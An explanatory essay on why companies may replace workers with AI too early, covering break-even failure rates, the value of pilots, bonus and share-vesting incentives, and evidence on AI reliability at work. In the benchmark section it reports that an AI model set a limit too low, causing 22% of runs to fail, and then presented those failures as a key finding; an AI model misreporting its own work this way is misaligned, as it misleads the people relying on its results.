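# Managerial incentives that push companies to replace workers with AI too early

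## When replacing workers with AI is too early

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work companies pay people to do, including answering customers, writing software and analysing data. Some companies have cut staff or held back hiring as a result. Salesforce, a business software company, said that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service, and Amazon's chief executive said in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the coming years. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, cites both cases but cautions that such examples do not prove that AI replaces workers one for one.

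A company may replace workers with AI too early, then find that the AI makes more mistakes than expected and have to hire again or accept worse service. One possible explanation is managers' incentives. A manager who gets a bonus for this year's profit, or who will soon leave the job, may find an early cut attractive even when it is bad for the company. But managers may also misjudge the technology in good faith, or have little choice but to follow competitors. Sometimes the company wanted to cut jobs anyway and used AI as a respectable reason.

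Choosing between these explanations requires a standard for "too early". Replacing workers with AI is too early when, given what the firm could know at the time, waiting or testing first had a higher expected value (the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability). A cut that was expected to make money can still be too early if waiting or testing first was expected to make more.

### What the firm saves and what failures cost

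The saving is easy to see. The firm stops paying wages and starts paying a smaller AI bill. Against that stand the tasks that the AI gets wrong and the workers would have got right. People make mistakes too, so the number that matters is the excess failure rate: the share of tasks that AI gets wrong, minus the share that the replaced workers got wrong. The replacement stops paying for itself when the extra failures cost as much as the firm saves, which happens at the break-even failure rate:

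excess failure rate at break-even = yearly labour saving / (tasks per year × cost per failure)

A hypothetical company has 100 customer-support agents who together cost $6.0m and handle 1m contacts a year. An AI system would cost $1.5m a year, so replacing the agents would save $4.5m before counting any extra failures. If each extra failure costs $50 in refunds, repeat calls and lost custom, the company breaks even when the AI's failure rate is 9 percentage points higher than the agents' ($4.5m / (1m × $50)). The company gains $2.5m a year if the difference is 4 points and loses $1.5m if it is 12.

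Companies can easily overlook their human agents' own error rate when judging an AI. If agents handle 93% of contacts correctly, an AI that handles 88% adds only 5 failures per 100 contacts, so replacement can be profitable even though 88% sounds unacceptable by itself. Whether it is profitable depends heavily on the cost per failure, which is harder to estimate. The break-even excess failure rate is 18 percentage points at $25 per failure, but only 4.5 at $100.

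*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives a more general version of the rule. Moving a task from a person to an AI system lowers a firm's risk-adjusted cost exactly when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the worker's. The AI's risk-adjusted cost is its direct cost plus a charge for unreliability, regulatory breaches and damage to reputation. The worker's is the direct cost plus a charge for errors, absence and turnover. Both versions of the rule compare costs once each arrangement is settled and leave out the cost of switching from one to the other.

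### Why a layoff is costly to undo

Dismissing workers is harder to reverse than cancelling a software subscription, which a firm can usually take out again the next month. A firm that dismisses a hundred people pays severance and, if the AI performs worse than expected, must also pay to recruit and train replacements, with months of reduced service in between. Many of the former staff will have found other jobs, and their replacements will start without the old team's knowledge, much of which nobody wrote down.

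Rohde calls the resulting shortfall capability debt, after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and need repair later. A firm takes on capability debt when it maintains its visible output by weakening the skills, review capacity and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on. In Rohde's account, managers see output that looks right and conclude that they have replaced the underlying ability, so they hire less and depend more on outside AI suppliers. The damage then builds up unnoticed as the remaining staff spend their time checking the AI's work, undocumented knowledge leaves with the people who held it, and fewer beginners get trained. The effects of training fewer beginners take the longest to appear. Junior staff learn on routine cases, so a support desk that hands all its routine cases to AI may some years later have nobody able to handle the difficult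 ones.

The size of this effect has not been measured. Rohde's paper synthesises other work, and most of its evidence comes from software development. Some of that evidence is dated. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Today's tools are much better, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure how AI affects productivity before cutting jobs.

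*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, proposes a procedure for including such costs in the decision. It scores each role for lost know-how, lost resilience, regulatory exposure and damage to trust. The know-how score gives 40% of the weight to how little of the role anyone can write down, 30% to how irreversible the loss would be and 30% to how critical the role is. A role that scores 0.70 or more on know-how or resilience stays with a person, even if the ordinary cost comparison favours automation. The weights are the lab's own judgement, so the scores don't estimate the losses in money, but they do suggest that the losses differ widely between jobs. A role that a manual could describe completely scores zero on the largest component of the know-how score, and parts of a support desk come close to that.

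### The value of waiting

Because layoffs are expensive to reverse, a firm gains by learning what it can before making them, and that gain is the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) traces the idea to work on investment by economists including Dixit and Pindyck (1994). According to this idea, a firm facing an irreversible step with an uncertain payoff should generally require more than a positive expected gain before it commits, because the ability to wait is itself valuable.

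In the support team example, suppose the company does not know whether the excess failure rate is 5% (probability 0.6) or 15% (probability 0.4). At 5%, the failures cost $2.5m a year and the company gains $2.0m; at 15%, they cost $7.5m and it loses $3.0m. Either a year of live use or a year-long pilot would reveal the true rate. The pilot costs $0.2m and leaves the agents in place. Severance is $1.0m and rebuilding the team costs $1.5m. The company looks two years ahead and ignores interest.

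| Choice | If the rate is 5% (probability 0.6) | If the rate is 15% (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at once | −1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 = +$3.0m | −1.0 − 3.0 − 1.5 = −$5.5m | −$0.4m |
| Pilot, then decide | −0.2 − 1.0 + 2.0 = +$0.8m | −$0.2m | +$0.4m |
| Keep the agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two possible rates is 9%, which is also the break-even rate, so a manager who used the average would expect AI and agents to cost the same to run. The pilot is worth $0.8m more than the immediate cut because it saves $5.3m if the AI turns out not to be good, though it gives up $2.2m if the AI is good.

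The pilot's whole advantage comes from the cost of undoing the layoff. If severance and rebuilding cost nothing, replacing at once would be worth $1.2m and piloting $1.0m, so the company should replace the workers immediately and see how the AI performs. The length of the horizon doesn't change the ranking. With a third year, the immediate cut becomes profitable, at $0.8m, but it is still premature because the pilot is worth $1.6m. With the original two years, the company should skip the pilot only if it puts the chance of the 5% rate above roughly 71%.

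In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than simply waiting only if it improves the later decision by more than it costs. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can use afterwards does not meet that condition. The support company should pay at most $0.6m for its pilot. If three months were enough to learn the rate, the pilot would be worth $1.3m, because the company could collect the gains for another nine months.

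### Bad decisions, bad luck and other people's costs

How a cut turns out is a poor guide to whether it was premature. Suppose a company has good evidence that the 5% rate is 80% likely. Replacing its agents at once then has an expected value of $1.3m, compared with $0.6m for piloting, so it should cut. That decision is reasonable even though there is a 20% chance that the company will hit the 15% rate, lose $5.5m and hire its agents back. A company that cuts when the 5% rate is only 60% likely is acting prematurely, but it still gains $3.0m if that rate occurs. A reversal, meaning that the firm refills the eliminated work by rehiring, new hiring, contractors or offshore staff, is therefore a reason to look into a decision but doesn't prove that it was wrong.

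The definition includes the phrase "could know", so a company that never ran the $0.2m pilot is still judged by what the pilot would have revealed, because the company could have run it.

A cut can be well timed for the firm but too early for society. The $50 in the example counts only what a failure costs the company. If each failure also costs the customer $20 in wasted time, the break-even rate for the company and its customers combined is 6.4%. At an excess rate of 8%, the company gains, but its customers lose more than it gains. Beginners who learn their trade at one firm often take it to another, so a firm that stops training them bears only part of the loss. Society also saves the agents' labour only to the extent that they find other useful work. Conversely, a company that cuts too early and fails at its own expense may still benefit society, because the rest of its industry can learn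 from the failure.

### Benchmark scores and reliability on the job

To apply the rule, managers need the excess failure rate for a particular job, but they mostly have benchmark scores, which are AI models' results on standard tests. These scores have risen fast, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why they overstate AI's usefulness at work. Many benchmarks compare AI with earlier AI instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them.

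Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on Epoch's own tasks by the standards it applies to staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under study. The researchers had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard for employees.

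AI's success rate on freelance projects is lower than the rates in the chart, but it has risen more steeply. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a real paid project, such as architecture, animation or data analysis work, at least as well as the professional who did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system managed 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. These projects are long and open-ended, while a support contact is a much smaller task. Because success rates differ so much between the chart and the freelance projects, using any single figure for "AI" in the break-even rule could mislead.

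*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), reports the closest test to the invented support desk. The researchers ran 15 models on general assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service, which involved refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. They gave each model every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the software tools fail. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. The newest models tested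 were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have since overtaken them, so the slow trend may not have lasted through the autumn of 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues also point out that the same AI can be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it works alone. If it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. This matters for layoffs because firms usually try out AI while the staff are still there to catch its mistakes, so the failure rate they measure will be lower than the rate after the staff leave.

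A trial can also miss rare, expensive failures. An average of $50 per failure could consist of 99 failures that cost $10 each and one that costs $4,010. At an excess rate of 5%, the $4,010 failure would occur about once in 2,000 contacts. A trial of 1,000 contacts would easily be enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 15% one, but more likely than not it would include no expensive failures. Such failures may be even harder to find with the newest models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 often performs at the level of a human expert but is still well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick also finds that its weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are presumably harder to catch, too.

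### What fast progress does to the timing

All of these failure rates are changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, find that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Prices are falling as well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, and two years later the rate is less than fivefold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

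Cheaper AI would not make replacing staff profitable for the support company if its excess rate stayed at 15%. If its whole AI bill fell thirteenfold, from $1.5m to about $0.1m, the break-even rate would rise from 9% to just under 12%. Free AI would raise it to 12%. Once AI costs far less than the staff, only better reliability can make replacement much more profitable.

Expected progress in reliability makes waiting valuable, but it also limits the harm of cutting jobs too early. Suppose the company knows that the excess rate is 12% this year and will be 5% next year. If it cuts now, it pays $1.0m in severance, loses $1.5m in the first year and gains $2.0m in the second, for a net loss of $0.5m. If it waits a year and then cuts, it has a net gain of $1.0m over the same two years. If the rate were going to stay at 12%, waiting would be worth nothing, because the company would never want to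 cut. Cutting early therefore costs the company $1.5m, but the mistake lasts only one year, after which its operation is the same as if it had waited.

Tewari works out when faster progress favours waiting. In the model, an AI system that a firm installs today captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements, because upgrading means rebuilding part of it. Let k stand for the firm's own ability to put AI to use, d for what it would add to that ability by running AI in earnest now, and P for the probability that adopting later will pay. Faster expected progress raises the value of waiting relative to installing now whenever

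k × P > ρ × (k + d)

With Tewari's illustrative values of 0.8 for k and 0.2 for d, and a P of 0.75, that is true for any ρ below 0.6. How easily the firm can upgrade may determine whether it should install immediately or run a pilot first. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the value of immediate installation from −0.10 to +0.36, in arbitrary units, which is more than the pilot's value of 0.12.

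Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, models the sunk cost of installing software and leaves layoffs out. Applied to staff cuts, the result suggests that firms should decide separately when to install AI and when to cut staff, though they often announce the two together. A support desk can often swap in a better model with little trouble, which is a reason to install AI early but not to dismiss the agents early. Much of k consists of knowing the workflow, judging the output and handling exceptions, and the agents hold a good part of that knowledge.

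Many premature cuts may be right decisions taken some years too soon. Banerjee and colleagues prove that once an AI-only arrangement becomes the cheapest, it remains so if the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises and the workers' stays the same. That result fits the idea, though it assumes that switching costs next to nothing, which is untrue of layoffs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on thousands of workers' ratings of AI output, makes a rough projection that by 2030 AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of attempts on most text-based job tasks, at a minimally sufficient level of quality. Near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker might take until 2035. With a break-even rate of 9%, failure on 3% to 12% of attempts could justify replacement or rule it out, depending on how often the workers fail. Where a job needs near-perfect work, a cut made today could stay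 premature for most of a decade if the projection holds, though AI has lately tended to beat projections.

For such cases, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include the option to keep the role for now and review it later. They assume that the risk from lost resilience falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, so a role that scores 0.73 today, just over their limit of 0.70, would pass on that measure in a review three years later. They also assume that the risk from lost know-how rises by 0.03 a year, because people's skills fade when AI takes the routine cases, even if the company keeps the staff.

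### When incentives are the cause

So far we have assumed that a company makes decisions like a person spending their own money. But in most large companies, managers make the decisions for the shareholders who own the company. An agency problem arises when those managers are rewarded for something other than the owners' long-run gain.

A manager who runs the support team, expects to move on after a year and has a bonus that depends on that year's labour costs can know every figure in the table and still prefer the choice that is worth less to the company. Replacing the agents at once saves $4.5m within the year, while the pilot costs $0.2m. Refunds may come out of another department's budget, unhappy customers may leave only when their contracts run out, and a successor will have to rebuild the team. Tewari's model doesn't include such a manager, though Tewari lists managerial incentives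 and accounting treatment among the things that could change the ranking of pilots and deployment.

An owner can make the same cut by honest mistake. One who wrongly puts the chance of the 5% rate at 90% will also replace workers at once, since on that belief cutting now is worth $2.15m and piloting $0.7m. From outside, the two decisions look identical. Competition can also lead a company to cut at once. If a year's delay would lose it more than $0.8m of business to cheaper rivals, cutting immediately is its best choice and so, by definition, not premature. Some AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts that the employer says are due to AI, involve no replacement at all. When demand has dropped and no AI does the work, the company is AI washing, which means overstating the part that AI plays.

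Incentives are the cause of a premature replacement only if the manager's reward rises with the early cut and is mostly unaffected by the later costs. The manager also has to know, or be able to easily find out, that waiting is worth more to the company. Finally, the same manager, with the same information, would have to have waited if pay had followed the company's long-run value. This last condition is the hardest to check because no one can observe the same manager making the same decision under different pay. The evidence has to come from comparisons, such as between executives who are close to a payout and those who are not, or between firms run by their owners and firms run by hired managers.

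Incentives can also contribute to honest mistakes. A manager who stands to gain from a cut has little reason to order a test that might weaken the case for it, and fluent AI output makes it easy to be optimistic. Rohde's mechanism therefore doesn't require bad faith. The manager may sincerely believe that the AI is ready, and the only sign of the incentive may be that no pilot was run.

A manager's private rewards can also favour keeping staff. Managers whose standing depends on the size of their department, or who would be blamed for a failed rollout, may keep workers long after AI could do the work. Managers who make honest mistakes should replace workers too late about as often as too early, unless they lean toward optimism about AI. The case that incentives cause early replacement is strongest where firms that tie managers' pay to short-term results tend to cut early and comparable firms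 with access to the same technology do not.

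## How bonuses and share awards reward early cuts

An annual bonus can reward managers for replacing workers with AI too early, even if nobody designed it to. The bonus depends largely on the year's results, and the savings appear in the accounts before most of the costs.

When a company replaces its support agents with AI in January, its wage bill falls at once. It also pays severance, but many companies exclude severance from adjusted profit, which is profit before items the company classes as exceptional. The AI immediately fails more often than the agents did, but much of the cost of those extra failures may come only after the company has closed its books and paid the manager's bonus.

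### The support manager's bonus

In the support company example, the AI's excess failure rate has a 60% chance of being 5% and a 40% chance of being 15%, and the expected cost of the first year's failures is $4.5m. Suppose a fifth of that, $0.9m, appears in the first year's accounts and the rest in the second year's. Replacing the agents at once saves $4.5m in wages after paying for the AI, and the company excludes the $1.0m of severance from adjusted profit. Replacing them therefore adds an expected $3.6m to the first year's adjusted profit, while the pilot subtracts $0.2m. A manager whose bonus is 2% of adjusted profit would expect to earn $76,000 more by cutting at once, even though the pilot is worth $0.8m more to the company.

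Changing the formula changes the expected profit on which the company bases the bonus:

| What the bonus formula counts | Replace at once | Pilot, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| One year, a fifth of failure costs, no severance | +$3.6m | −$0.2m |
| One year, a fifth of failure costs, severance | +$2.6m | −$0.2m |
| One year, all failure costs, no severance | 0 | −$0.2m |
| One year, all failure costs, severance | −$1.0m | −$0.2m |
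| Two years, rebuilding costs but no severance | +$1.8m | +$2.2m |
| Two years, neither rebuilding costs nor severance | +$2.4m | +$2.2m |

The one-year bonus stops favouring the cut only if it counts severance and more than about 82% of the failure costs reach the accounts within the year. Counting severance alone, or all the failure costs alone, does not reverse the manager's preference.

Even a one-year profit bonus that counts everything cannot make this pilot attractive to the manager, because the pilot costs money in the first year and pays off only in the second. Keeping the agents and testing nothing leaves profit unchanged, which is better for the manager than losing $0.2m on the pilot. The company avoids the premature cut but misses a pilot worth $0.4m to it.

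A bonus based on two years of results favours the pilot over the cut, even if the calculation leaves out severance. But it favours the cut if the company also leaves out the $1.5m cost of rebuilding the team, perhaps by calling it part of the same restructuring. It also favours the pilot only if the manager still has a stake in the second year's results, either because they stay or because the company can claw the bonus back.

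The effect of a bonus also depends on the profit target. If the board has already planned the cut, it may raise the target by the expected $3.6m, so the manager earns nothing extra by going ahead. But a manager who then has doubts and runs a pilot instead will miss the target by $3.8m. A bonus can therefore discourage managers from postponing a planned cut, as well as tempt them to make an unplanned one.

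### Why companies leave severance out

*Impact of Non-GAAP Earnings and Adjustments on Incentive Plan Payouts* lists restructuring charges, including severance, first among common bonus adjustments. Its authors, Kesner and Pakela, work at Pay Governance, a firm that advises boards on pay. The usual argument for excluding these charges is that a bonus should reflect operating results that managers control, without distortion from unusual events. That makes sense for a swing in exchange rates, but managers choose to lay people off. Kesner and Pakela note that some companies count an unusual expense when calculating bonuses because management had control over it, even though they exclude it from the profit they present to investors.

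A better argument for the exclusion is that counting every cost can deter managers from worthwhile replacements. Suppose severance at the support company were $3.0m and everyone knew that the excess failure rate was 5%. Replacing the agents would be worth $1.0m over two years, but it would reduce first-year profit by $1.0m if the company counted every cost. A manager whose bonus depended on that first-year profit would keep the agents too long.

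In *The Effect of Restructuring Charges on Executives' Cash Compensation*, Dechow, Huson and Sloan (1994) studied 182 restructuring charges at 91 large US companies between 1982 and 1989. The companies' bonus plans had no provision for excluding restructuring charges, but the board committees that set pay shielded chief executives' cash pay from them anyway. Dechow and colleagues conclude that the committees did not want to discourage worthwhile restructurings.

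Leaving severance out of bonus calculations also protects executives when a restructuring is a bad one. A paper published by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, describes how executives can benefit twice, because their annual bonus excludes the immediate cost and their shares gain from any later improvement. Excluding severance makes managers less likely to cut jobs too late but more likely to cut them too early. Which effect matters more depends on how well the company can judge the AI beforehand.

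### How companies pay executives for AI

Few companies pay their top executives directly for AI. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty) reports a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, in which US public companies tell shareholders about executive pay and other matters. Only 58 companies, or about 2%, included AI in executives' incentives, and only 12% of those, about seven companies, used an explicit AI metric. A later count, published that August in *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (Cockle and Haggerty, 2026), found 65 companies. Of these, 14% used an explicit metric, 57% made AI part of a broader goal such as efficiency or transformation, and 29% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

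Any pay incentive for top executives to replace workers too early must therefore come mainly from ordinary measures such as profit, margins and share returns. Haggerty thinks many companies expect AI's benefits to reach pay through these measures. The support manager's bonus also has no AI metric, yet it still rewards the cut. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, argues that managers who have invested heavily in AI face pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. Ma and colleagues found that US public companies' announcements of AI investment and of AI job cuts rose together, but Ma does not compare how those companies paid their managers.

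Haggerty suggests that AI may lead companies to put more weight on measures such as productivity per employee, which could make the problem worse. If the support company measured contacts handled per employee, the figure would jump the day the agents left, even if the AI handled the contacts badly.

For chief executives, shares matter more than the annual bonus. FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO pay grew nearly 6% in 2025, fueled by huge compensation deals* (2026) reports an Associated Press survey of 337 chief executives of large US companies in the S&P 500. Their typical pay was $17.7m, as boards rewarded higher profits and share prices. Particle News adds that stock awards were the largest part, with a median of $10.9m. At a large company, a chief executive would need savings much larger than $3.6m at one support desk, or a strong response from investors, to gain noticeably. The department's own manager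 has more to gain from savings of that size.

The AI goals that companies disclose vary widely. Batish and Gordon collected examples in *AI as a Performance Metric* for Equilar, a company that tracks executive pay. Qorvo, a chipmaker, based 20% of a share award in its long-term plan on exploring and deploying AI tools to raise efficiency and reduce costs. This example comes closest to rewarding labour savings, and Qorvo measured performance over only one year. Juniper Networks gave a 10% weight to winning business in AI networking, and Recursion Pharmaceuticals gave about 16.7% to leading the use of data and AI in drug research. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its sustainability measures with AI goals, including executives' own AI literacy.

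Salesforce bases half of one stock option award on recurring revenue from two products, Agentforce and Data 360, and the other half on how many tasks AI agents complete on its platform. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, this is one of the few disclosed long-term plans with AI measures. The award mainly encourages executives to get customers using Salesforce's AI rather than to replace Salesforce's own staff. In most companies' bonus plans, strategic and individual goals together count for only 20% to 30%, and AI is only part of that. None of the Equilar and Pearl Meyer examples includes a target for cutting jobs.

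### Rewards for using AI and limits on hiring

Proxy statements cover only the top executives. Some companies have linked pay to AI use more openly for lower-level employees. For most technology workers at Starbucks, a quarter of the bonus depends on department goals that include AI adoption, half on company results and a quarter on individual performance, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Software developers must use an AI assistant several times a week to meet the adoption target.

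HR Grapevine (2025) reports that Meta told staff "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in performance reviews. Under the new review system, top performers can receive bonuses of up to 300%, while the roughly 3% of staff who may be rated as not meeting expectations get none, according to Fortune (2026). heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage* reports that Meta also plans to measure how much employees use AI.

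Managers can meet a target for AI use without cutting jobs. A support manager, for example, can do so by giving all 100 agents an AI assistant or by running the pilot. The target can even make the pilot more attractive by offsetting the pilot's effect on the profit bonus. But if the company measures AI use by the share of contacts that AI handles without a person, replacing the whole team scores close to 100%, while a pilot that keeps the agents in place may score much less.

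AI-use targets can also mislead the people who set them. Cockle and Haggerty warn that use may rise without better service, lower costs or higher productivity. Executives who see high usage figures may believe that the AI is ready to take over workers' jobs. By July 2026, employers were reconsidering incentives that simply reward using AI more, as they began to feel the costs, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

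Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast bases bonuses partly on company results and does not reward employees for how much they use AI or how much time they save. Managers still receive regular reports on each employee's AI use. The policy avoids paying for pointless AI use, but if Mimecast measures company results over one year, it has the same timing problem as the profit bonus.

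Some companies restrict hiring instead. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told teams in 2025 that before asking for more staff they must show why AI cannot do the work. Shopify also counts AI use in employees' evaluations, according to Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees*. If the support company adopted such a hiring rule and a fifth of its agents left each year without replacement, its 100 agents would fall to 80 after one year and 64 after two. It would pay no severance. It could also start hiring again if failures rose, so the rule would be easier to undo than a mass layoff and in some ways would resemble a slow pilot.

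The rule still favours AI, because a manager who wants to hire has to prove that AI can't do the job. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* objects that "you can't prove a negative." A support manager who doesn't know whether the excess failure rate is 5% or 15% can't show that AI is unable to do the job, and nobody can show that it is able to. Under the rule, this uncertainty counts against hiring. Beginners are hurt most, because they need vacancies to enter a trade.

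### How vesting dates affect investment

The best evidence that the timing of pay changes executives' decisions comes from how they behave shortly before they can sell shares. This evidence predates the AI layoffs, so it can't establish whether pay has led any company to replace workers with AI too early.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses vesting dates, when shares or options granted to executives become theirs to keep or sell, to examine whether pay influences spending cuts. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who do not would be misleading, because a chief executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut spending, even if pay has no influence on the cuts. Boards usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the amount vesting in a particular quarter is unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Executives often sell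 after vesting, which gives them more reason to care about the share price in that quarter.

Edmans and colleagues used US pay data from 2006 to 2010, with 26,724 observations, each covering one chief executive at one company for one quarter. They compared quarters within the same company and adjusted for its size, finances and investment opportunities, and for the chief executive's age, tenure and other pay. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more in shares, and growth in research spending and net capital investment was lower by an annualised 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. For the median company, that meant about $1.8m less investment a year.

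In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue positive earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. Chief executives tended to sell shares soon after such guidance. Edmans and colleagues roughly estimate their average gain from the higher share price at $24,000, so fairly small personal gains may be enough to influence decisions.

Cutting investment is not always bad for a company, since chief executives may invest too much when nothing restrains them. But Edmans and colleagues found no matching improvement in sales growth or operating costs, which suggests that the cuts were not part of a general drive for efficiency. The cuts were also larger at companies where big investors, who have more reason to study long-run value, held a smaller share. Investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, as would happen if executives had postponed useful projects. The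 result also held for shares granted at least two years before they vested. This makes it less likely that boards had timed vesting for periods when they expected few good investments, because such periods would have been hard to predict that far ahead.

These tests support the short-termism explanation, in which managers give up larger later gains for smaller gains that show sooner, but they do not settle the matter. The evidence that pay changes decisions is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such short-term actions reduce long-run value.

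Ladika and Sautner found a similar pattern using a different study design. They studied hundreds of companies that removed vesting periods from options to avoid an accounting charge under a new rule. The rule took effect at different times depending on when each company's financial year ended, which made the timing almost random. Once chief executives could exercise their options earlier, they cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more shares.

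For the support company, these findings apply more to skipping the pilot than to dismissing the agents. The pilot is a small investment that lowers this year's profit and pays off next year, the kind of spending that executives cut. But installing AI can require a large investment, so a chief executive with shares about to vest might postpone the AI and keep the staff. Neither study measured layoffs. A more direct test would check whether AI-attributed layoffs are more common in quarters when many of the chief executive's shares vest, and whether companies later reverse those layoffs more often.

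### How far ahead executives' pay looks

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, measure how long executives wait for their pay. They define pay duration as the average vesting period of all the parts of a pay package, weighted by value. Salary and annual bonus count as zero years. An executive who receives $800,000 in salary and bonus and $200,000 in shares that vest after one year has a pay duration of 0.2 years.

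Olin Business School's research summary, *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, reports an average pay duration of 1.22 years for executives at S&P 1500 companies between 2006 and 2009, and 1.44 years for chief executives. The support company's pilot takes two years to prove better than the immediate cut, so much of the pay would arrive before the full result. Some executives might still consider the second year, because the average combines immediate cash with shares that vest later.

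Companies whose chief executives had shorter pay durations also had higher abnormal accruals, a sign that managers may have used accounting choices to raise current profit at the expense of later profit. But this is a correlation, and companies choose pay duration partly to suit their business. Those with more long-term assets and research tend to use longer durations. Deferring pay may not remove the problem. In the theoretical model in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019), managers manipulate their results more in their final years, even under the best possible contract.

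### What chief executives earn after layoffs

Executive rewards sometimes follow layoffs closely. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025, a committee of Meta's board approved larger executive bonuses a week after the company laid off about 5% of its workforce. The timing alone does not show that the layoffs led to the larger bonuses.

Hallock (1998), in *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance*, tested whether layoffs are generally linked to higher chief executive pay. Companies that had announced layoffs in the previous year paid their chief executives more and gave them larger percentage raises. But large companies are more likely to announce layoffs, and they also pay their chief executives more. The pay premium disappeared when Hallock controlled for lasting differences between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself in other years.

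University of Arkansas' *Layoffs and CEO Compensation* describes a later study of the 1990s boom in which chief executives of companies with layoffs received 22.8% more total pay, mostly in stock. Their salaries and bonuses were 10.4% lower in layoff years (Claims Journal, 2006), so a study of cash pay alone could miss a reward paid in shares. However, the gap in total pay may partly reflect the kind of differences between companies that Hallock controlled for.

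Chief executives may also cut jobs in the hope of higher pay. In *Payoffs for layoffs?*, Bentley, Fulmer and Kehoe (2018) find that chief executives paid less than their peers are significantly more likely to announce layoffs the following year. A struggling company might both pay its chief executive less and cut more jobs, so this pattern does not by itself show that they cut jobs to raise their pay.

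Many chief executives dislike making layoffs, and pay incentives have to overcome that reluctance. Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier (2023), in *CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs*, studied more than 12,000 layoff announcements. When a chief executive died or left because of illness, the successor made more layoffs, and investors tended to welcome them. This suggests that some of the earlier chief executives had kept more staff than was best for shareholders. Where that is true, a bonus that rewards cutting may move late layoffs closer to the right time. The same bonus is more dangerous when the executive has no such reluctance and nobody has tested the AI.

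## What share prices tell managers about layoffs

Shares make up the largest part of a typical chief executive's pay at a large US company, so a layoff that lifts the share price also rewards the executive who ordered it. Many people believe that AI layoffs lift share prices. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a study of social media posts, repeats the claim that shares often rise when companies present job cuts as part of an AI strategy, citing CBS News. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* (November 2026), the management scholar Peter Cappelli calls such announcements "the kind of thing investors want to hear."

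Most available measurements contradict this belief. On average, shares have barely moved or have fallen slightly after layoffs attributed to AI. The share price can still give managers a reason to cut early, even when investors see through what they are doing.

### How investors can push managers to borrow profit

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) built a model in which managers inflate profits even though investors recognise that they do. Many economists in the 1980s had thought that a manager who cared about the share price would not be short-sighted, because investors would recognise inflated profits and the manager would gain nothing by inflating them.

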